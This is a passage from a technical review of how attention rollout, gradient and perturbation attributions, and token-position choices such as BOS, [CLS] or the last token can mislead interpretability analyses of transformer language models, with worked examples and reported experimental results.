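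Position codes that favour nearby tokens work against the drift. ALiBi, for example, lowers each attention score by m for every position of distance. With ALiBi, the rollout credit in a network with t layers peaks roughly t/(eᵐ − 1) positions back. For 32 layers, this is about 26 positions when m is 0.8 and about 300 when m is 0.1. A map can therefore peak in the middle of the text because of the position code and the network's depth alone.

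It isn't obvious whether this bias comes from the method or the model. In an attention-only network, the final hidden states are exactly P times the input vectors, apart from the value matrices. Given the attention weights, rollout therefore describes the mixing correctly, and the bias comes from the network. Wu and colleagues confirmed this on small trained networks. The networks had to find the label of a queried item among eight item–label pairs, and in training the answer was equally likely to be in any position. For the test, they put the same item in two positions, only one with the correct label, and then swapped the two. Accuracy was higher when the correct label came with the earlier item, and the preference for early positions grew with depth under every position encoding they tried. A network with residual connections computes something different, so attention-only rollout is the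 wrong calculation for it.

### Measuring the residual connection

Herasimchyk and colleagues replace the fixed half with a weight λ that they measure separately in each layer:

R = (1 − λ)I + λA

I is the identity matrix. λ is calculated from the lengths of the hidden state before the attention step, the vector that attention adds, and their sum. If the hidden state has length 9 and attention adds a vector of length 1 in the same direction, λ is 0.1. If the added vector is at a right angle to the hidden state, λ is about 0.06, and if it points the opposite way, λ is 0.

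This changes the theorem. Under assumptions similar to those of Wu and colleagues, the credit collapses onto the first token if and only if the sum of λ over all layers grows without limit as the network gets deeper. Any fixed λ above zero meets this condition, so the credit still collapses under the half-and-half rule. Real models have a finite number of layers, so the theorem doesn't directly determine whether the credit collapses in them. But its bounds depend on the total amount of mixing, so that is the quantity to look at, and it can differ a lot between two models of equal depth.

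The team tested the idea on ten language models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the last row of the rollout and compared it with each position's influence on the prediction, measured by gradients and averaged over 1,000 texts of 256 tokens. The table shows the distance between the two profiles for five of the models. A distance of 0 means the profiles are identical, and 1 means all the credit would have to move from one end of the text to the other.

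| Model | Layers | Attention only | Half identity | Measured λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon RW 7B | 36 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| MPT 7B | 32 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| BLOOM 176B | 70 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.09 |

Over three collections of text, the average distance was 0.62 for attention alone, 0.60 for the half-and-half rule and 0.09 with the measured λ. If a rollout puts everything on the first token, its distance equals the average position of the measured influence. A distance near 0.6 therefore means that the measured influence lies, on average, slightly past the middle of the text, while the rollout places it at the beginning.

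For the Qwen models, Herasimchyk and colleagues used the value-weighted scores S from above instead of the raw attention weights. The two fixed rules failed there as badly as elsewhere, so correcting for the value vectors is not enough if the residual connection is treated incorrectly.

Gradients can have positional problems too, so the team repeated the comparison by setting the input embeddings to zero one at a time. The ranking of the three versions didn't change, with average distances of 0.64, 0.63 and 0.10, and the two measures of influence differed by 0.06. The team also multiplied the output of every attention layer in six models by 0.8 or 1.2. The rollout correctly predicted whether the influence of the first and last 26 positions would rise or fall in all 24 comparisons, though four were too close to zero to be reliable. The actual changes were mostly smaller than predicted.

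This is good evidence that the half-and-half rule misrepresents deep decoders, but the advantage of the measured λ is not always large. On texts of 2,048 tokens, the half-and-half rule was nearly as close for BLOOM 7B (0.15 against 0.14) and MPT 7B (0.18 against 0.16). The lengths also cover all positions at once, so in a model with massive activations, the first token's hidden state could dominate them, and λ would then be a poor measure for ordinary tokens. The biggest limitation for an analyst is that the method predicts an average profile over many texts, and Herasimchyk and colleagues don't offer it as an explanation of a single prediction.

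### Position alone as a baseline

For the ALiBi models, the team removed the content from the attention scores. The resulting matrices contained only the mask and the distance penalty, so they were the same for every text. With the measured λ, they still reproduced the average influence profile of MPT 30B to within 0.02. Any attribution for that model that shows high credit at the two ends and little in the middle may just reproduce a profile that does not depend on the words.

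One way to deal with this is to work out what position alone would produce and to compare the real map with that. Suppose that the key at position i is the sum of a part Pᵢ that depends only on the position and a part Eᵢ that depends on the content. For a query q, the exponential of the attention score then splits into two factors:

exp(q·kᵢ/√d) = exp(q·Pᵢ/√d) · exp(q·Eᵢ/√d)

Applying softmax to the first factor's scores alone gives the head's positional kernel. In the first layer, this kernel is the attention pattern the head would have if all tokens were identical. Dividing the actual attention weights by the kernel leaves the content factor, up to a constant.

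For example, suppose a head's kernel for four positions is (0.5, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1) and its actual attention in some text is (0.5, 0.1, 0.3, 0.1). The first token has the largest weight, but its position alone accounts for that weight. Only the third token gets more than its baseline, with 1.5 times as much (0.3 instead of 0.2), so its content increased the attention to it.

In the smallest GPT-2, some heads' kernels cover only the last few tokens, some decline slowly with distance, and some are nearly flat. In later layers the hidden states also contain information about position, so the split into two parts becomes an approximation. An analyst can estimate the positional part there by averaging the keys at each position over several hundred texts. The first few positions need separate treatment, because their share of attention depends on how strongly the head is using the sink in a given text.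 In models with rotary position codes, the kernel depends on the key as well as the query, so a head has no single fixed baseline.

The same comparison works for a rollout. In the three-token example, position alone gives a baseline of (0.787, 0.176, 0.037) after three layers. If a real text gave (0.70, 0.26, 0.04), the first token would still have by far the most credit, but slightly less than its baseline, while the middle token would have about one and a half times its baseline.

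A high ratio shows what is unusual about the attention in one text, which may not be what the model used. One head in the fifth layer of the smallest GPT-2 attends almost entirely to the previous token in nearly every text. Position fully explains its attention, so every ratio would be close to 1. But the head copies information about that token, which later heads need to repeat a phrase correctly. The value vectors carry this information, and the kernel doesn't measure them.

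### Needed or informative?

A model often predicts text very badly once the attention sink at the first token is removed. This suggests that the token matters, contrary to the claim that attention to it means little.

If removing a heavily attended token's vector damages the model's output, the token does matter, but the damage shows only that the model needs something at that position. To test whether the content of the position informed the answer, one replaces the vector with the one from another text and checks whether the answer changes. For a BOS token in a causal decoder, this swap changes nothing because the vector is the same in every text.

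Similarly, a linear regression's predictions become badly wrong without the intercept, but the intercept can't explain why the model predicts a higher value for one case than another. The massive activations that Owen and colleagues studied in Llama 2 7B are comparable. The model performs badly without them, but it works almost as well when they are replaced with their average over other texts.

So "the output depended on BOS" can be true and reasonable to report about the architecture. But most readers of an attribution want to know what in this particular input led to the output, and the statement doesn't answer that question. The distinction also applies to other positions, such as a full stop that acts as a sink, though there the result of the swap isn't known in advance.

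Zhu and colleagues' BOS Summary method gives the BOS token some content by letting it attend to the whole prompt in one layer. They chose the layer for each model and benchmark using a tenth of the data and tested on the rest, though accuracy hardly varied with the choice of layer over much of the network's depth.

To check that the token had become informative, they took the BOS vectors from 500 prompts and tried to match each one to its prompt, using the average of the prompt's other hidden states. Random guessing would be right 0.2 percent of the time. At the best layer, accuracy was about 68 percent in Qwen2.5-VL 7B and 97 percent in Qwen3-VL 8B. Without the change, the BOS vector was practically the same for every prompt.

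Performance improved on average, but unevenly. On the image benchmarks MMStar and M3CoT, BOS Summary had the best accuracy of the methods compared in all four models. On POPE, which tests whether a model describes objects that aren't in the picture, it came first in only one of the four. In text-only tests, the average score of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 56.2 with ordinary step-by-step prompting to 60.9, and that of Gemma 3 12B from 68.0 to 70.8. Part of the Llama gain came from reversing a loss caused by step-by-step prompting, which had lowered accuracy on the reading test RACE from 83.3 to 78.6 percent. BOS Summary raised it to 84.0. On QuAC, which asks for passages from a text, both models had a higher word-overlap score when they answered directly, without step-by-step prompting or BOS Summary. An earlier method called OutRo also opens the mask for sinks, and its developers found that this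 step alone brought only marginal gains on questions about video and sound.

In every model tested, later positions attended to BOS less once it carried information about the prompt, so an analyst who looked only at the attention maps would have concluded that BOS mattered more when it carried none. In the Gemma image models most of the freed attention went to the picture, and in Qwen3-VL almost all of it went to the question and the instructions. A larger drop in attention also didn't mean a larger improvement. Attention to BOS fell by 52 percentage points in Qwen3-VL and by only 2 in Llama 3.1 8B, but the average score improved by 1.4 points over the best competing method in Qwen3-VL and by 3.6 in Llama. The two models took different tests, so these numbers aren't strictly comparable.

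## Do gradient and perturbation methods avoid positional bias?

Gradient and perturbation methods measure how the output responds to changes in the input, without using attention weights. They therefore account for value vectors, residual connections and feed-forward networks, which removes the main faults of attention maps and attention rollout. But positional bias remains. In controlled tests, some of these methods select certain positions far too often, and even an exact gradient can peak at both ends of a text in an untrained network.

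### How the methods work

*Interpreto* (2025), which presents a software library for attribution, points out that gradient and perturbation methods are closely related, because a gradient is the limit of ever smaller perturbations.

The vanilla or plain gradient of token j is

gⱼ = ∂f(x)/∂xⱼ

where f(x) is the score to explain, such as the model's raw score for a class, and xⱼ is the token's embedding. Like the embedding, gⱼ has hundreds of entries, so analysts often take its length as the token's importance. A variant called gradient × input takes the dot product gⱼ·xⱼ, which can be negative.

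Plain gradients fail where the output has levelled off. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), start from a neutral input x′, the baseline, and add up the gradients along the straight line to the real input:

IGⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xⱼ dα

For text, the baseline can be a row of zero embeddings. The token scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

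LIME needs no gradients. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin proposed it in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), and *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) describes the usual procedure for text:

1. Delete words from the text to make many variants.
2. Run the model on each variant.
3. Give more weight to variants that are closer to the original.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the output from the words present. Its coefficients are the attributions.

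Repeated runs of LIME can give different results.

SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory. Imagine adding the tokens to an empty input one at a time. The value of token j is the change in output when it joins, averaged over all n! possible orders:

φⱼ = (1/n!) · Σ [f(S ∪ {j}) − f(S)]

S is the set of tokens already present in a given order. An exact calculation for 20 tokens needs about a million runs of the model, one for each subset, so software approximates it.

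These methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. Suppose a review contains two words of praise, and a classifier's score is the number of such words, capped at 1. The plain gradient is zero for both words because strengthening either one cannot raise the score above the cap. Deleting either word alone also leaves the score at 1. Integrated gradients and SHAP give each word an attribution of ½, and so does LIME if it weights all variants of the review equally.

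### Random strings with random labels

The random-label experiment of Kamp and colleagues, described earlier for full stops and commas, covered three datasets and six methods. The strings in one dataset mixed "the", "table" and full stops. Another dataset contained only full stops and commas, and the third had 20 different punctuation marks in random order. Each had 8,000 training strings and 1,000 test strings. The team fine-tuned BERT and ModernBERT with ten random seeds each and applied LIME, a SHAP variant, plain gradients, integrated gradients, and versions of both gradient methods multiplied by the input.

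For each test string they recorded the position of the top-ranked token. They removed special tokens such as [CLS] before ranking, so index 0 in their results is the first ordinary token, and any credit on [CLS] is invisible. The top ranks form a distribution P over the 20 positions, which they compared with other distributions using the Jensen–Shannon distance:

JS(P‖Q) = √(½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)), with M = ½(P + Q)

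KL(P‖M) is the sum of P·log₂(P/M) over all positions. The three metrics use this distance in different ways:

- Bias-agg is the distance between a method's distribution, pooled over all ten seeds, and the uniform distribution.
- Bias-cons is the average distance between the distributions from two seeds, over all 45 pairs. A low value means that the seeds agree.
- Bias-attr is the average distance between one method's pooled distribution and those of the other five methods.

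With 20 positions, a method that always picked the same one would have a Bias-agg of 0.92. A method that picked one position 76 percent of the time and the others evenly would score 0.66. If it picked that position 16 percent of the time, it would score 0.16. An unbiased method should pick each position 5 percent of the time. Chance alone gives a score of about 0.02 for 10,000 independent rankings, so only the lowest values in the table are close to chance.

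| Method | BERT, words and full stops | BERT, full stops and commas | BERT, 20 marks | ModernBERT, words and full stops | ModernBERT, full stops and commas | ModernBERT, 20 marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| SHAP variant | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| LIME | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Average of all six | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.06 |

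Plain gradients had the strongest positional bias in five of the six columns. LIME and SHAP were less biased, but their attributions on BERT were still far from even across positions, so switching from gradients to perturbations reduces the bias without removing it. Integrated gradients had the best score on BERT's full stops and commas (0.11), but scored 0.23 on the 20 marks, no better than SHAP.

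Plain gradients on ModernBERT have a positional bias that their score of 0.05 doesn't show. On the same strings, their lexical score, the distance from uniform of the distribution of top ranks over the 20 punctuation marks, was 0.56. The method strongly preferred certain marks, and since each mark was equally likely to be at any position, this spread the top ranks evenly over the positions. When the strings contained only full stops and commas, the lexical score was 0.01 and the positional score was 0.66. A preference for certain words can therefore hide a preference for certain positions, and this could also happen in ordinary text, which contains many different words.

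Bias-cons averaged 0.26 for BERT and 0.21 for ModernBERT, so models that differed only in their random seed often favoured different positions. Pooling their results can make a method look less biased than it is on any single model, because a run that favours the start and one that favours the end partly cancel out.

### Why sufficiency and comprehensiveness missed the bias

Researchers often check an attribution with two scores:

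sufficiency = f(x) − f(r)

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x∖r)

Here f is the probability of the true label, r is the input reduced to its top-ranked tokens, and x∖r is the input without them. If the attribution is good, the top-ranked tokens alone should preserve the prediction, so sufficiency should be close to zero. Removing them should lower the probability of the true label, so comprehensiveness should be high. Kamp and colleagues swap the two measures in their verbal descriptions, but their formulas match the usual definitions, such as those in *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025).

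On the strings of 20 punctuation marks, plain gradients scored 0.00 on both measures for both models. The other methods' sufficiency was between −0.07 and 0.00, and their comprehensiveness was 0.00 or 0.01. You can't tell from these scores which method was usually the most biased, and a sufficiency of zero, taken at face value, would count as a perfect result.

Kamp and colleagues say this happened because the models had nothing to learn. A classifier that gives every string a probability of about 0.5 will still do so after any deletion, so the difference is zero whichever token the attribution ranked first.

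The averages would be close to zero even if the model responded to the deletions. Suppose removing the top-ranked token lowers the probability of class A from 0.8 to 0.6. If the string is labelled A, comprehensiveness is 0.2. If it is labelled B, the probability of the true label rises from 0.2 to 0.4, and comprehensiveness is −0.2. With random labels, both cases are equally common and cancel out unless the choice of top token depends on the label. Such dependence may explain the SHAP variant's sufficiency of −0.07 on ModernBERT, since a signed method that explains the true label selects tokens that raise its probability.

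These scores can therefore show that a model has learned nothing, which is how Kamp and colleagues suggest using them, but not that an attribution on such a model is unbiased.

Another weakness of the scores, on tasks that a model has learned, is that an input with most of its tokens missing is unlike anything in the training data. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) uses soft versions of the scores, which set a random part of each token's embedding to zero, with a probability that depends on that token's importance score, so every token keeps its place. This makes the test inputs less unusual but would not have helped with random labels.

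### Three sentences in every order

To test whether the bias persists when there is a real signal to detect, the team fine-tuned the same two models to recognise causal statements. They combined sentences from texts on subjects such as climate change and traffic congestion into groups of three, either all causal or all non-causal, and included each group in all six possible orders. This gave 5,400 training texts and 600 test texts. Both models learned the task, with F1 scores above 0.98.

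In each group, one sentence presumably has the strongest causal signal. Across the six orders, that sentence comes first twice, second twice and third twice. If an attribution follows the signal, its top-ranked token should therefore fall in the first, second and third sentences equally often.

The biases were mostly small. BERT's attributions leaned slightly towards the last sentence, which is consistent with its tendency to favour late positions in the random strings. For ModernBERT on causal texts, LIME had a Bias-agg of 0.01 and the SHAP variant 0.11. If the SHAP variant favoured only one position, 0.11 would mean that position received about 45 percent of the top ranks instead of 33. Both methods perturb the input and were applied to the same models, so whether a method is gradient-based or perturbation-based doesn't determine how biased it is.

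The ranking also changed. For BERT on causal texts, integrated gradients were the furthest from an even distribution, although they had been among the least biased methods on the random strings. An analyst therefore can't assume that a method with little bias on one benchmark will have little on another.

Because the design controls for words and positions, Kamp and colleagues again attribute the bias to the methods, but the models could themselves be biased. A classifier that sees three causal sentences needs only one of them and might rely on the last, in which case an attribution that favours the last sentence would be correct. As *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) argues, a faithful attribution of a biased model reflects the model's bias, which can help to diagnose it. The difference between LIME and SHAP on ModernBERT is better evidence of a method effect,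 since no property of the model alone can explain it.

### Exact gradients that still favour the ends

A correctly computed gradient can still vary with token position for reasons that have little to do with the words. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* measured how strongly each input embedding affects the last hidden state in an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model with random weights. Over 2,048 tokens, the influence was high at the beginning, low in the middle and high at the very end.

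The reason is the same as for rollout, since random weights make attention nearly even. Leaving out the residual connection, the influence density at a relative position x after H layers is

ρ(x) = (ln 1/x)ᴴ⁻¹ / (H − 1)!

With one layer, every token has the same influence. With two layers, a token 1 percent of the way into the text has 4.6 times the average influence, and a token in the middle has 0.69 times the average. The full formula, which includes residual connections, had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the measured gradients. Removing the rotary position embeddings from the model hardly changed the gradients.

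The trained model's gradient, averaged over 200 texts, had the same broad rise towards both ends, but it also had sharp local peaks. When the experiment joined 300-token excerpts from different documents, these peaks appeared at the joins in the trained model but not in the untrained one. Training had therefore made the model sensitive to a change of document, while the broad rise was there before training. The gradient accurately measures sensitivity in both models, but the broad rise is not evidence that the first and last words were especially informative to the model.

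Attention sinks add to the gradient at the first token. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, show that the gradient of the loss with respect to the value vector at position s in a head is

∇vₛ = Σₜ aₜₛ gₜ

where aₜₛ is the attention weight from position t to position s and gₜ is the gradient of the head's output at position t. If 100 later tokens each give the first token a weight of 0.8 and their gradients are equal, it receives 80 times the gradient of a single token. An ordinary position to which they each give 0.01 receives one times that gradient. Across Qwen, Llama and GLM models, the gradient at the first token was typically 10 to 100 times the average over the next 31 positions.

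This doesn't translate directly into an attribution map. Chen and colleagues used the training loss, which sums over predictions at many positions, while an attribution usually explains one output. They also measured the gradient after the normalisation that precedes each attention step. Passing back through that normalisation shrinks the gradient roughly in proportion to the size of the hidden state. In the earlier example with 4,096 channels, one at 1,000 and the rest at 1, the gradient shrinks at least 15-fold if the normalisation has no learned scaling. The first token's importance in a gradient map of an inner layer can therefore depend on whether the software takes the gradient before or after normalisation.

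If the first token is BOS, its gradient also describes a change that never happens, since the embedding of BOS is the same in every text. Perturbation methods have a similar problem. Deleting the first token moves every other token one place forward and can make the second token the new sink. Some models that were always trained with BOS predict very badly without it, so a deletion test would rank BOS as the most important token in almost any text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) excludes such cases by defining scores as faithful only if they predict the effects of interventions and the model was trained with such interventions.

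Replacing a token, unlike deleting it, keeps the other tokens in their positions. ReAgent, one of the methods compared in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), replaces each token with plausible alternatives and measures the change in the output. This measures something slightly different from deletion, namely how much the output depends on having that token rather than a likely substitute.

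### The same words in ten positions

In ordinary text, some words are more common at the start of a sentence than at the end, so a difference between positions may be caused by the words in them. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* avoids this problem with a ten-word window that moves through the text one word at a time. Each word enters the window at the tenth position and shifts one position at a time until it reaches the first. The paper discards words near the edges of the text that don't pass through all ten positions, so every position contains the same words.

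For each window they computed layer conductance, an extension of integrated gradients to the hidden states inside the model. The conductance of position s in layer ℓ is

C_ℓ(s) = Σ_d ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂h_ℓsd) · (∂h_ℓsd/∂α) dα

where f is the raw score of the next token, d runs over the dimensions of the hidden state h, and α moves the input from zero embeddings to the real text. The first factor is the output's sensitivity to the hidden state, and the second is how fast the hidden state changes along the way. The team scaled the results to add up to 1 in each window and averaged them over all words.

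They applied this to GPT-2, GPT-Neo 2.7B, Phi-2 and Llama 3 8B, using two stories, three Wikipedia articles, three scientific abstracts and a scrambled version of one story. In early layers, the last two positions had about 30 to 40 percent of the importance, compared with the 20 percent they would have if it were spread evenly. Their share rose steadily with depth, and in the final layer almost all the importance was at the last position. The first two positions had more than 25 percent in the early layers of Llama 3 and GPT-Neo, but much less in Phi-2, and their share fell in later layers. Windows of 50 words gave similar results, with a deeper dip in the middle.

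The increase in recency with depth is partly inevitable. The model predicts the next token from the hidden state at the last position, so the other positions can affect the prediction only through the remaining attention layers. After the final layer no attention layers remain, so in any decoder the last position receives all the attribution, even though its hidden state contains information from the whole window. The trend therefore shows where information is stored at each depth, not that deep layers use only the most recent word. Attributions at early layers are better evidence of which words matter, because each hidden state there still mostly represents its own word.

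The correlation above 0.99 between texts, including the scrambled one, also needs some care, because one large peak can dominate a correlation over ten positions. For example, two profiles could both give the last position 65 percent and positions two to eight 3 percent each. If one gave the first position 6 percent and the other gave it 3, with the ninth position taking the rest, they would still correlate at 0.997. The result is more informative for the early layers, where the peak is lower. There it supports the claim that the overall profile comes from the model and the measuring procedure rather than the text. Word type did make some difference, with function words such as "the" and "of" showing a stronger recency effect and nouns and verbs a stronger primacy effect.

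The first position's importance may come partly from the zero baseline. If all embeddings are zero, every position in Llama starts out identical, and the earlier test with one repeated token suggests that no sink can form. A sink then appears somewhere between the baseline and the real text, and the first position's conductance includes the effect of that change. In GPT-2, the position vectors can maintain a sink even at the baseline, unless the software also sets them to zero. The same primacy score may therefore mean different things in the two models. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) instead uses a baseline for layer conductance that replaces every token with token number 0, which is an exclamation mark in GPT-2's vocabulary.

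The window itself is another possible source of the bias. Its first word is at the start of the model's input and can become an attention sink, unless the tokenizer adds a BOS token. In the full story, the same word would be in the middle and would not have this role. Moving the window puts each word in the first position in turn, but the average for that position still includes the effect of being at the start of the input. Recency is less open to these objections because it appears in all four models and with both kinds of position encoding.

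### Is agreement between methods evidence?

Kamp and colleagues ask whether a method that disagrees with the others is more likely to be wrong. In their random strings, the method furthest from the other five (the one with the highest Bias-attr) also had the highest positional Bias-agg in all six combinations of model and dataset. This rule would be convenient because analysts can compare methods on any text but rarely know the unbiased distribution.

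The result partly follows from how the metrics work. If most methods are close to uniform, the one furthest from uniform will also be far from the others. But if five methods favoured the first position and the sixth had no bias, the sixth would have the highest Bias-attr. So the rule works only when most methods are nearly unbiased, which is what the analyst wants to find out.

Methods can also agree because they reduce to the same calculation. For a linear model f(x) = Σ wⱼxⱼ + b, the gradient with respect to xⱼ is wⱼ everywhere, so integrated gradients give wⱼ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ). SHAP gives the same result if it uses the same baseline, because adding a feature changes the output by the same amount whichever other features are present. With a baseline of zero, both equal gradient × input, so agreement among the three methods counts as only one piece of evidence.

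*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested attribution methods on 116 learned features inside a language model. In its linear setting, SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × activation gave identical attributions. These had a correlation of 0.26 with the features' importance, as measured by changing the features at the last token. Although the three methods agreed, their attributions did not predict whether a feature would raise or lower the output (correlation −0.05, indistinguishable from zero). The weights of a simple probe predicted this direction much better, with a correlation of 0.41.

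Disagreement between methods is also hard to interpret. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that methods that people treat as interchangeable often have rank correlations below 0.5. It argues that such disagreement reveals an error only if the methods explain the same output with the same baseline and kind of perturbation. Plain gradients and SHAP usually differ in these respects, as in the example with two words of praise.

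A comparison is more useful when it shows which parts of a profile stay the same across methods. In *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution*, Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva (2025) compared integrated gradients, gradient × input and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over several noisy copies of the input. They used these methods to explain predictions of a story's next word and of its readers' brain activity, both made from the same language models with contexts of at least 640 words.

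In next-word prediction, importance peaked sharply at each end of the context for most models. Mamba 1.4B, which has no attention layers, had the early peak with gradient × input and SmoothGrad but not with integrated gradients. Llama 3.2 1B had regular waves of high and low importance with integrated gradients and gradient × input, but not with SmoothGrad. The waves also disappeared with shorter contexts and with a second set of stories. An analyst who used only one method and one story might have reported the waves as a property of Llama.

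For brain activity, the peak at the end was broader and the peak at the beginning was weaker. The language models and attribution methods were the same, so the profile also depends on which output is explained.

Another way to test a profile is to move the text being predicted. *Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025) did this with diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens and can use the text on both sides. When the masked question moved from the right end of the input to the centre or the left end, the peak in the gradients moved with it. The models were therefore most sensitive to text near the question, wherever the question was. If the question had always been at the right end, this preference would have looked like a bias towards late positions. With the question at the right end, LLaDA-MoE also had a peak at the beginning of the input, which a preference for nearby text can't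 explain.

Some researchers now use gradient attributions to train models, so positional bias can affect training as well as explanations. *GRAIL* (2026) is a reinforcement learning method that uses gradients to weight each step in a model's reasoning by its contribution to the answer. The weights were highest in the first and last tenth of the reasoning. The paper attributes this to the causal mask and to closeness to the answer, which would raise the gradients at both ends regardless of content. It also suggests that the peaks mark where the reasoning went wrong. If so, the peak should move to the middle when the error is there. If the peaks come only from the mask and closeness to the answer, training rewards or penalises some steps more than others because of their position.

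## Is the last token or the [CLS] token a safe summary of the input?

The last token of a decoder and the [CLS] token of an encoder are reasonable candidates for a summary because, unlike the first token of a decoder, they can draw on the whole input. But neither is safe by default. In BERT before fine-tuning, averaging all positions worked clearly better than using [CLS]. In decoders, the last token often works well, but some information can be easier to read from a few tokens earlier.

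### Access without storage

The last token and the [CLS] token can attend to every input token, so changing any token can change their hidden states. But a hidden state that depends on every token can still lack a particular fact about the text.

Suppose a one-layer decoder has no position codes and adds to each position the unweighted average of the vectors it can attend to. Its hidden state at the last position is the same for "good start bad end" and "bad start good end", because both texts contain the same four words and finish with "end". Replacing any one of the words would change that state, but no probe could recover from it whether the start or the end was good. Real models have position codes and many layers, which let them keep track of word order, but nothing in the architecture guarantees that this information reaches the last position.

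The information stored at a position depends on the training objective. A decoder learns to predict the next token, so training favors storing information that helps with that prediction in the hidden state at the last token. There is less pressure to store other information there, because later positions can attend to the original tokens directly. BERT's developers trained [CLS] to predict whether the second of two passages followed the first in the source text. A model may be able to predict this largely from the passages' topics, without encoding much else about them.

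### [CLS] before and after fine-tuning

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Text Representation from BERT*, compared four ways of getting one vector from plain BERT: the hidden state of [CLS], the hidden state of the separator [SEP], the average over all positions, and the maximum of each dimension over all positions. For the classification tasks, they trained a logistic regression on these vectors. The table gives scores averaged over BERT's layers, with the best result of any model in the study set to 100.

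| Type of task | [CLS] | [SEP] | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic similarity | 34.1 | 13.0 | 84.5 | 80.7 |
| Text classification | 90.7 | 88.9 | 95.4 | 89.7 |
| Entailment | 72.4 | 66.1 | 89.3 | 87.1 |
| Surface information | 45.6 | 42.8 | 78.9 | 47.3 |
| Syntactic information | 78.2 | 72.2 | 86.0 | 75.7 |
| Semantic information | 90.3 | 86.7 | 93.7 | 89.5 |
| All types | 68.6 | 61.6 | 88.0 | 78.3 |

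Averaging came first in every row. [SEP] came last in every row, although it can attend to exactly the same tokens as [CLS].

The 50-point gap on semantic similarity probably overstates how much information [CLS] lacked. [CLS] starts with the same embedding in every sentence and has to collect all information about the sentence through attention. This puts it at a disadvantage in the lower layers, and these scores weight all layers equally. Similarity tests also often compare two vectors directly by the angle between them, so a vector can score badly even if it contains the relevant information, because other differences dominate the angle. In text classification, where a trained classifier can pick out the useful dimensions, [CLS] was less than 5 points behind.

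Fine-tuning changes this, because the classifier's loss then trains [CLS] directly. Behrendt and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning reduced the differences between ways of combining tokens. *MaxPoolBERT* tested whether [CLS] still misses information after fine-tuning. One variant took the maximum of the [CLS] vectors from the last three layers. A second added a randomly initialized attention layer that let [CLS] attend to all final-layer positions once more. The third took the maximum over the last three layers at every position, then applied the extra attention layer.

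They fine-tuned each variant three times on the nine language tasks of the GLUE benchmark. The average score on the validation sets was 79.63 for ordinary BERT and 80.02, 80.70 and 80.88 for the three variants. More than a third of the last variant's gain came from one task, WNLI, which has only 634 training examples. Ordinary BERT scored 49.8 percent on it, no better than chance, and the last variant scored 55.4. Accuracy rose from 63.4 to 66.1 percent on RTE (2,500 training examples), fell from 84.3 to 83.8 on MNLI (393,000) and stayed at 90.65 on QQP (364,000).

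[CLS] seems to learn to collect what a task needs if there are enough labelled examples, so [CLS] in a fine-tuned classifier and [CLS] in plain BERT are different cases for an analyst. In the classifier, the [CLS] vector also determines the prediction, so it is the right place to look when explaining that prediction, whether or not it summarises the text well.

### Where "Boston is in the US." becomes true

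Decoders have no [CLS] token, so most probes for truth read the last token instead. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, use the sentence "Boston is in the US." to argue against this choice. If each word is one token, "Boston" is at position 0, "US" is at position 4, and the last token, at position 5, is the full stop.

The text at positions 0 to 3, "Boston is in the", is neither true nor false. The model may already assign a high probability to "US" as the next token, but the hidden states at these positions don't depend on whether "US" or "UK" follows. The hidden state at "US" is the first that can reflect whether the claim is true.

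An analyst who probes the full stop therefore assumes that the model has compared "US" with stored information about Boston, that attention has carried the result to the full stop, and that the result is still readable there in the chosen layer. If the model finishes the comparison at "US" in layer 12, attention can carry the result to the full stop in layer 13 at the earliest. A probe on the output of layer 12 would find the result at "US" but miss it at the full stop, unless the model had also computed it there separately.

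The full stop does have one advantage, because the claim isn't settled until that token. After "Boston is in the US", the sentence could still continue with "Virgin Islands", which would make it false.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad built a probe that doesn't fix the position in advance. It uses multiple-instance learning, a method for data in which each label belongs to a group of items. Here the group is a sentence and the items are the hidden states of its tokens. The probe for true statements learns in three stages:

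1. Fit a linear classifier to whole sentences, assuming that every true sentence contains at least one token with a truth signal and that no other sentence does.
2. Score all tokens in the true sentences. Label a token as positive only if it is among the highest-scoring and belongs to the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia."
3. Train a second linear classifier on the individual tokens with these new labels.

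A second probe does the same for false statements, and a third for statements that are neither true nor false. A final step turns the three scores into probabilities. The "neither" statements are about invented things, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." The full set has more than 22,000 statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, and the team tested 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters.

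Older probes, which only separate true from false at the last token, did moderately well at that position but often classified statements about invented things as true or false. They did much worse when they had to score every token and use the highest score. The new probe did about equally well in both settings and transferred best to other subjects.

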